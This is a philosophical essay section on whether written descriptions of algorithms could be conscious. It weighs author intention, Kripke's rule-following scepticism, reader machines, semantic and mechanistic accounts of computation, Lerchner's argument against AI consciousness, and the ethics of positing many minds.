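Whatever their results, the experiments on silent neurons concern tissue whose parts can act on one another, which digits on a sheet of paper can't do. Anyone who thinks that descriptions can be conscious therefore still has to answer step 3 of Percy's argument, that nothing physical makes one language the right one. Appealing to simplicity doesn't answer it, because nobody has explained why a long decoder should prevent an experience. The remaining candidates for fixing the right language are a person who gives the marks a meaning, a machine that reads them, and a history or environment that gives them a use.

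### What the author meant

For ordinary programs, we can usually settle which language is right by asking what the author meant. If an engineer writes 00101001 in the row language, the drawing describes an adder, and a colleague who reads it by columns and builds a comparator has misunderstood her. Schweizer, in *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, takes a similar view of working machines. He argues that a physical system implements a computation only because an observer ascribes one to it, so implementing a computation isn't an intrinsic property of the system. This causes no problem for engineering, because engineers and their customers can do the ascribing.

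Percy objects that a theory of consciousness can't rely on observers in this way, because it leads to an infinite regress. Suppose a sheet of paper is conscious because Anna reads it as the right algorithm. Anna is conscious too, and on the same theory her brain carries the right algorithm only if somebody, say Ben, reads it that way. Ben then needs a reader too. The chain can't go on forever, because there aren't infinitely many readers. Anna and Ben can't make each other conscious, because neither could start reading until the other had. If the chain ends with someone who is conscious without being read, whatever explains that person's consciousness could also explain Anna's, and readers would be unnecessary.

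Percy also points out that if consciousness depended on observers, outsiders could change whether you are conscious, not just what they know about it. Appealing to the author instead of the reader avoids this, because nobody can change what the author meant once she has finished writing. But two engineers could each write 00101001 on a sheet of paper, one meaning it to be read in rows and the other in columns, and the sheets could be identical atom for atom. If these were descriptions of minds, one sheet might be in pain while the other felt nothing, only because the engineers had different readings in mind when they wrote them.

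### Kripke's adding machine

The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a more basic doubt in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), which is whether anything about a person determines which rule she is following. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* outlines his argument. Suppose that all the numbers somebody has ever added were smaller than 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus":

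x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Her past answers fit both functions, so the sceptic says she should now have answered 5. She might reply that she learned to add by counting two heaps together, but the sceptic can say that by "counting" she meant something that agrees with counting only for small heaps. Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, notes that the problem remains even though most people have added numbers above 57. Each of us has some larger number we have never added, and the sceptic can use that one.

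Kripke applies the argument to computers. A written program does not settle which function it is meant to compute, because the sceptic can reinterpret its instructions as well. If the engineer writes "read in rows" at the top of her drawing, that note also has to be interpreted.

A working machine raises two further problems, because it is finite and it can break down. A machine that accepts numbers of up to eight digits fits addition, but it fits equally well a function that matches addition for those numbers and gives 5 for all longer ones. If a gear slips and the machine gives 14 for 7 + 8, we call this a fault because we know what the designer wanted. A designer who wanted 14 would say the machine was working correctly. So the machine alone doesn't determine which of its answers are mistakes.

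Buechner (2018), in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?*, thinks that the argument threatens not only theories of mind but also the usual definition of computers as physical machines that perform computations. If no physical fact settles which computation a machine performs, he suggests, we may never know just what computers are. Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argues that we can answer Kripke with only a minor change to the usual definition of physical computation, and without making it circular.

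Neither of Kripke's problems is as serious for a causal theory of consciousness as for a theory of arithmetic. A brain has a limited memory and a limited life, so a theory of its experiences doesn't have to say what it would do with infinitely many inputs. The theory also doesn't need a standard for whether the brain is working correctly. After a stroke, a person's experiences depend on what her brain does now, whatever it did before or evolved to do. We could similarly treat the machine with the worn gear as correctly implementing a slightly different algorithm. We would still have to decide how much random error to ignore, but that wouldn't depend on what the designer wanted.

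A written algorithm has no behaviour to appeal to, so this reply can't help it. The author's intention may not help either. The encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Paul Boghossian, who observes that if the sceptical arguments work, they work against the contents of thoughts as well as the meanings of words. The engineer's intention would then be as open to reinterpretation as her drawing. If the sceptic is wrong, something about her mind or her life gives her words a definite meaning, but that something isn't on the paper.

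### A machine that reads the page

A machine that reads the marks without being conscious would stop Percy's regress. Living cells contain such machinery. In most of a human cell, the three-letter RNA sequence UGA marks the end of a protein. In the cell's mitochondria, which have their own machinery for making proteins, the same three letters add the amino acid tryptophan. Nobody has to interpret the letters in either case. An engineer could likewise build a machine that takes a card with 00101001 on it and wires up a circuit row by row.

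Douglas Hofstadter defends a related view in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He suggests that a meaning belongs to an object to the extent that the object affects intelligent readers in a predictable way. If any intelligent beings who found a gramophone record in space would eventually work out that it held music, we can reasonably say that the music is in the record. This criterion works best for long, redundant texts, which have only one short solution. It can't settle whether 00101001 describes an adder or a comparator, because readers could easily find either language.

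It is hard to decide which machines a theory of consciousness should count, just as it was hard to decide which keys should count for the encrypted disk. If it's enough that a reader could exist, then every language qualifies, because somebody could build a reader for any of them. If the reader has to exist, then building a column reader in another city would give the sheet a second experience, and scrapping the last row reader would take away the first.

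We could require instead that the machine be connected to the sheet and switched on, so that there is a physical fact about how the marks would affect what happens next. But then the candidate for consciousness is the sheet and the machine together, and the machine provides all the causal connections. The pair is an ordinary running computer while it runs the algorithm. Until then it is idle but ready to respond, and only a theory that allows idle systems to be conscious would count it as conscious.

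Cells read DNA, which shows that a pattern can have a definite reading without a conscious reader. But this gives us no reason to think that the pattern already has the properties of what it specifies. The DNA in a laboratory freezer specifies an organism, given the right kind of cell to read it, but it doesn't grow or digest anything.

### Function, history and surroundings

Some philosophers look for the right reading in the computing system's wider context. On a *semantic* account, what a system computes depends partly on what its states represent. Shagrir (2006) defends such an account in *Why We View the Brain as a Computer*. He argues that neuroscientists describe the brain as a computer when they want to explain patterns in the information its signals carry.

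The gate with three voltage ranges shows how this could work. Suppose its inputs come from two smoke detectors that send more than 2.5 volts when they detect smoke, and its output opens a sprinkler valve at anything above 2.5 volts. The sprinkler then starts if either detector finds smoke, so in this building the gate computes OR. If we replace the detectors and the valve with ones whose threshold is 5 volts, the sprinkler starts only if both detectors find smoke, so the same gate computes AND.

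Percy quotes a later paper in which Shagrir accepts that a laptop's user partly decides what its states mean. Shagrir adds that, presumably, no external observer decides what the computations in our brains are about. Percy notes that Shagrir doesn't have to say what does decide it, because that paper isn't about phenomenal consciousness.

Gualtiero Piccinini's *mechanistic* account explains computation without appealing to representation. He holds that a computing system is a mechanism with the function of manipulating states according to a rule. We can call the states whatever we like, but as Ma and Kanai explain, how the mechanism processes its physical states determines which of them belong to the same digit. For example, 2.0 volts and 2.1 volts count as the same digit if the rest of the circuit responds to them the same way.

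Neal Anderson and Piccinini develop this approach in *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024). Their robust mapping account is meant to rule out mappings that do the computing in place of the system, as the mapping for the paper tape did. Percy describes an especially strict version, in which the physical changes have to match a single computation one to one. He thinks this would remove most of the freedom to choose inputs and outputs but make the choice of where the system ends even more important.

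Under the mechanistic account, a sheet of paper has no reading on its own, because no mechanism is processing the ink. If we feed the sheet to a machine, we are again considering the sheet and the machine together.

A text's history may be the most promising way to give it one correct reading without a present reader. On this account, a drawing from an office where everyone wrote tables in rows describes an adder, even if the office has closed and nobody remembers the convention. But a coffee stain that happened to form the same digits would describe nothing, so only the drawing could be conscious. The theory would also have to deny experience to a brain that formed by accident, even if its neurons behaved normally for the one second it existed. Anyone who thinks such a brain would have experiences needs another explanation for them.

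Hemmo and Shenker object to the general idea that a system's interaction with its environment can single out one computation. The sprinkler valve is also a physical system, and sorting its exact states into "open" and "closed" is only one of infinitely many ways to sort them. We could say that the water in the pipe makes this the right way, but then we need a reason to sort the water's states into "flowing" and "still". Hemmo and Shenker argue that this regress never ends. Anyone who stops it by declaring one way of sorting correct has added a fact that physics does not contain, which is why they call such theories dualistic.

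This objection is strong against the claim that exactly one computation is really there, but weaker against the claim that the OR computation is there. Hemmo and Shenker say that every way of sorting the states picks out a real aspect of the system. So the valve's response to 2.5 volts is as real as anything else about it, and a semantic theorist could accept that the gate has other real aspects. Anyone proposing a theory of consciousness would then have to say which aspects matter, or accept that one brain can have several minds.

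### Giving up on computation

Someone who finds none of these candidates satisfactory could conclude that computation is never enough for consciousness. Searle reaches this conclusion because he thinks something is a symbol only if an observer interprets it as one, whereas a mind exists regardless of how anyone interprets it. In his view, brains produce consciousness through their biological causal powers.

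Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, agrees that computation depends on observers, but he wants to keep a computational science of the mind. He sets out the argument about buckets of water roughly like this:

1. A bucket of water does not have a mind.
2. Implementing the right computational architecture is fundamental to the brain's having one.
3. On a liberal view of implementation, the bucket implements that architecture too.
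4. Anything that implements the architecture has a mind.
5. So the bucket has a mind, which contradicts step 1.

Computationalists usually deny step 3 by tightening the definition of implementation. Schweizer instead denies step 4, known as the *computational sufficiency thesis*. He says other sciences manage without a similar thesis. For example, geologists have no simple condition that makes a collection of particles a tectonic plate. He thinks scientists should begin with the capacities they want to explain, such as using language or planning, and then ask whether computation explains them. The bucket isn't a counterexample, because it has no such capacities.

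This is a reasonable proposal for a science of intelligent behaviour, but it is harder to apply to experience. Schweizer thinks that having a mind is a matter of degree, with no sharp line between amoebas and apes, and that scientific usefulness can help us decide where to apply the word. Geologists can decide in this way whether to count a small fragment of crust as a plate, but whether somebody is in pain doesn't depend on what is useful to scientists. Schweizer has allowed that the observer-dependence of computation may rule out computational explanations of conscious experience, though not of other parts of psychology.

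Stoica also concludes that computation alone is not enough for a mind, because what a device computes depends on how we choose to interpret it. His own device supports only part of this. No relabelling of its knob, switch and pointer turns it into an XOR gate, so some facts about what it computes don't depend on our choice.

The most discussed recent version of the argument is by Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind, although he says that his conclusions are not his employer's, according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026). His argument goes roughly as follows:

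1. Physical changes in a machine are continuous. A circuit may settle at 5 volts, but the physics doesn't label that state "1".
2. Computation requires a finite set of symbols, so somebody has to treat a range of physical states as one symbol. Lerchner calls this "alphabetization".
3. Symbols get their meaning from concepts, and an agent can form concepts only from its own experience.
4. So computation presupposes a conscious agent, whom he calls the mapmaker, and cannot be what produces one.

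To illustrate step 2, Lerchner imagines a device that goes through a fixed series of voltages. Depending on the key we use, the series could represent a melody, the same melody backwards, or a stream of share prices. He infers that no single computation is intrinsic to the device. Since all AI programs depend on alphabetization, he concludes that making them larger or more complicated will never make them conscious.

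Lerchner thinks an artificial system might be conscious because of its physical constitution, but never because of its program. He therefore doesn't claim that only living things can be conscious. *Computation enables action*, a critical post on Less Wrong, opens by saying that there's nothing magical about biological brains, and Lerchner could agree with that.

A more serious problem is that Lerchner moves from how we describe a machine to what the machine does. Geologists need concepts to describe a volcano, but volcanoes erupted before there were geologists. Lerchner says a change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event that disappears from the computation only because a mapmaker treats the two voltages as the same. But if the next gate responds to both in the same way, they are equivalent for that gate however anyone classifies them. The melody example shows only that we can't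 work out what a series of voltages stands for from the voltages alone.

Lerchner also argues that the meaning of a computation has no causal power. A logic gate switches because its voltage crosses a threshold, not because anything hurts. But a neuron fires for the same reason. Lerchner holds that pain in a brain is part of the physical process, so it can have physical effects. A computationalist can say the same about a computer by claiming that pain is the way its physical causes are organized. To rule this out, Lerchner needs a separate reason to think that experience depends on the material and not on its organization.

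*From Maps to Metabolism* is more sympathetic to Lerchner. It traces Lerchner's main claims to earlier writers, including Searle and Bishop, and proposes that consciousness depends on self-organizing physical processes grounded in metabolism. Like Lerchner, it leaves room for artificial consciousness. This kind of theory doesn't have to pick out a right language, because a metabolism doesn't need to be interpreted. But it gives up the substrate neutrality that attracted many people to the computational theory, and it still has to explain why metabolism should matter.

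Lerchner's argument is strongest when applied to a written algorithm. A gate in a circuit can group the voltages it receives from another gate by how it responds to them, but nothing groups ink marks on paper into 0s and 1s until a person or a machine reads them.

### Counting only causes

Ma and Kanai defend the computational theory against Lerchner by limiting it to organization that a system has whether or not anybody describes it. They accept that labels such as "1" are arbitrary, but deny that dividing a system into parts is arbitrary in the same way, because a division can be wrong.

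Two engineers who give the adder's voltages opposite labels will still agree about every future voltage, so neither is mistaken. But the claim that the second input doesn't affect output A is false whichever labels they use.

Ma and Kanai propose two conditions that a computational property must meet to be relevant to consciousness. The first is that relabelling the system's variables must not affect whether the system has the property. They compare this to a triangle on a graph, which keeps its angles and the ratios of its sides if we swap the axes. The second is that the variables must constrain one another in a way that shows up when we intervene on them. A strip of two metals that bends when heated fails this condition, because in a simple description only one variable changes. On a strict reading, the two-digit counter also fails, because its right digit affects its left digit but not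 vice versa.

A written algorithm meets neither condition. Reading 00101001 in a new language gives a different algorithm without changing the ink, and erasing the third digit leaves the other seven as they are. By this test, choosing a language for a text is like choosing a label, so step 3 of Percy's argument is true of texts. But a claim about what causes what in a circuit can be false, so causes can rule out many readings of a running machine.

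Ma and Kanai make clear that the two conditions are only necessary. The conditions also leave the scientist to decide where the system ends, which variables to study and which interventions to consider. Ma and Kanai reply that evidence constrains these choices, and that once we have made them, the system's own behaviour determines how finely to divide its states. But they admit that different ways of working out the right level of detail can give different answers for the same system. *From Maps to Metabolism* similarly objects that attempts to tie computational descriptions to neural mechanisms limit the observer's role without removing it.

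These problems are smaller than the one about languages. Moving the boundary of a brain slightly changes the system only slightly, while changing the language can produce any algorithm at all. The more serious problem for a computationalist who requires causes is that unused connections then seem to matter to experience, which Maudlin finds incredible. Requiring causes also means giving up the idea that a written algorithm could be conscious.

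### Accepting the minds

The remaining option is to accept every reading and all the minds this implies. Percy suggests that our resistance to this idea may not be good evidence against it. Between the ages of about one and three, children learn to imagine what the world is like from another person's perspective. He thinks evolution would have favored limiting this ability to creatures whose responses to us affect us, especially other people. We should therefore expect it to give us no sense of minds in ponds and rocks, whether or not they are conscious.

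This weakens one objection to near-panpsychism, but it isn't evidence for the extra minds. It may also weaken the case for the computational theory. Many people find it obvious that a silicon copy of a friend would be conscious because it would talk and act like the friend, and that intuition presumably comes from the same evolved ability.

Percy cites the philosopher Luke Roelofs, who argues in *No Such Thing as Too Many Minds* (2022) that it isn't absurd for one human being to contain many minds. Several philosophical theories imply that we do. For example, if your brain is conscious, then your brain without one of its atoms seems to have everything it needs to be conscious too, and we could leave out any one of a huge number of atoms. Such minds would share nearly all their parts, so accepting them need not mean accepting a huge number of separate lives.

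This helps with Percy's example of a person standing in a river, since every conscious system there includes the person. It helps much less with a pail of water that we can read as any algorithm. The minds in the pail would not overlap with anybody's brain, and they would have every kind of experience and share only the water.

Accepting them also has the consequence that Spoilar noticed in Zuboff's story. Our experiences would no longer be good evidence about the physical world, including evidence that pails of water exist.

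### Moral obligations to many minds

If a pail of water contains every possible mind, some of those minds are in agony, and we might wonder whether we are allowed to pour it out. Tomasik proposes a way to think about such cases in his essay *How to Interpret a Physical System as a Mind*. Instead of looking for the one correct interpretation, we can consider many and give more weight to the plausible ones. He treats the weights as an expression of what we care about, so they don't have to track a hidden fact about which minds exist. The moral importance of an object is then

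the sum, over all interpretations, of (weight of the interpretation) × (value of the experience it implies).

The eight-digit strings show how much depends on the weights. Suppose the adder is a happy mind with a value of +1, the comparator is a miserable one with a value of −1, and the other 254 devices have no value. Suppose we also give all 256 keys the same weight. For any string, exactly one key turns it into the adder and exactly one turns it into the comparator, so the total is always zero.

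Even if the values did not cancel out, the total would be the same for every string, because each string can be read as each device exactly once. Rearranging the pebbles changes which key gives which mind, but not which minds there are. So if all readings count equally, changing a pattern can't help or harm anybody unless it changes the number of parts.

The result is different if simple readings count for more. Suppose we give half the total weight to the key 00000000, which leaves the digits alone, and divide the other half equally among the remaining 255 keys, so that each gets 1/510. Then we have:

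| String | Weight of the happy reading | Weight of the miserable reading | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00101001 (the adder in the row language) | 1/2 | 1/510 | About +0.498 |
| 01001001 (the comparator in the row language) | 1/510 | 1/2 | About −0.498 |
| 11010010 (the coin tosses) | 1/510 | 1/510 | 0 |

If we use Tomasik's method and give weight to interpretations of written algorithms, then printing a thousand copies of a miserable mind's algorithm would be a thousand times as bad as printing one, even if all the copies stayed in a warehouse, and burning them would be merciful. We could avoid this conclusion, consistently with his method, by giving no weight to any interpretation of something that isn't running. But we would then need a reason to care about running, and we can't get one from simplicity.

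Percy thinks that near-panpsychism may require little of us in practice. He cites *The Ethical Implications of Panpsychism* (2024), in which Joseph Gottlieb and Bob Fischer argue that we have few obligations to subjects we cannot interact with or understand. If we don't know what is good or bad for a pond, or whether anything is, we can't do much for its sake. Percy adds that this concerns only how we should act if such minds exist, so it is no argument against their existence.

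The argument works best if our ignorance is complete. Suppose that pouring out a pail affects a billion subjects, each by one unit of welfare, and that we think it is equally likely to help or harm each of them. The expected effect is zero. But if slight evidence made harm 50.001 per cent likely and benefit 49.999 per cent likely, the expected loss would be 20,000 units. With enough subjects, even very weak evidence about their welfare could outweigh our ordinary reasons for acting.

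Ignorance would also not excuse inaction if a book contained a mind's algorithm in plain notation. If we knew that running the algorithm would produce agony, and believed that the written version had the same experience, we would know that the book was in agony and could end its suffering by burning it.
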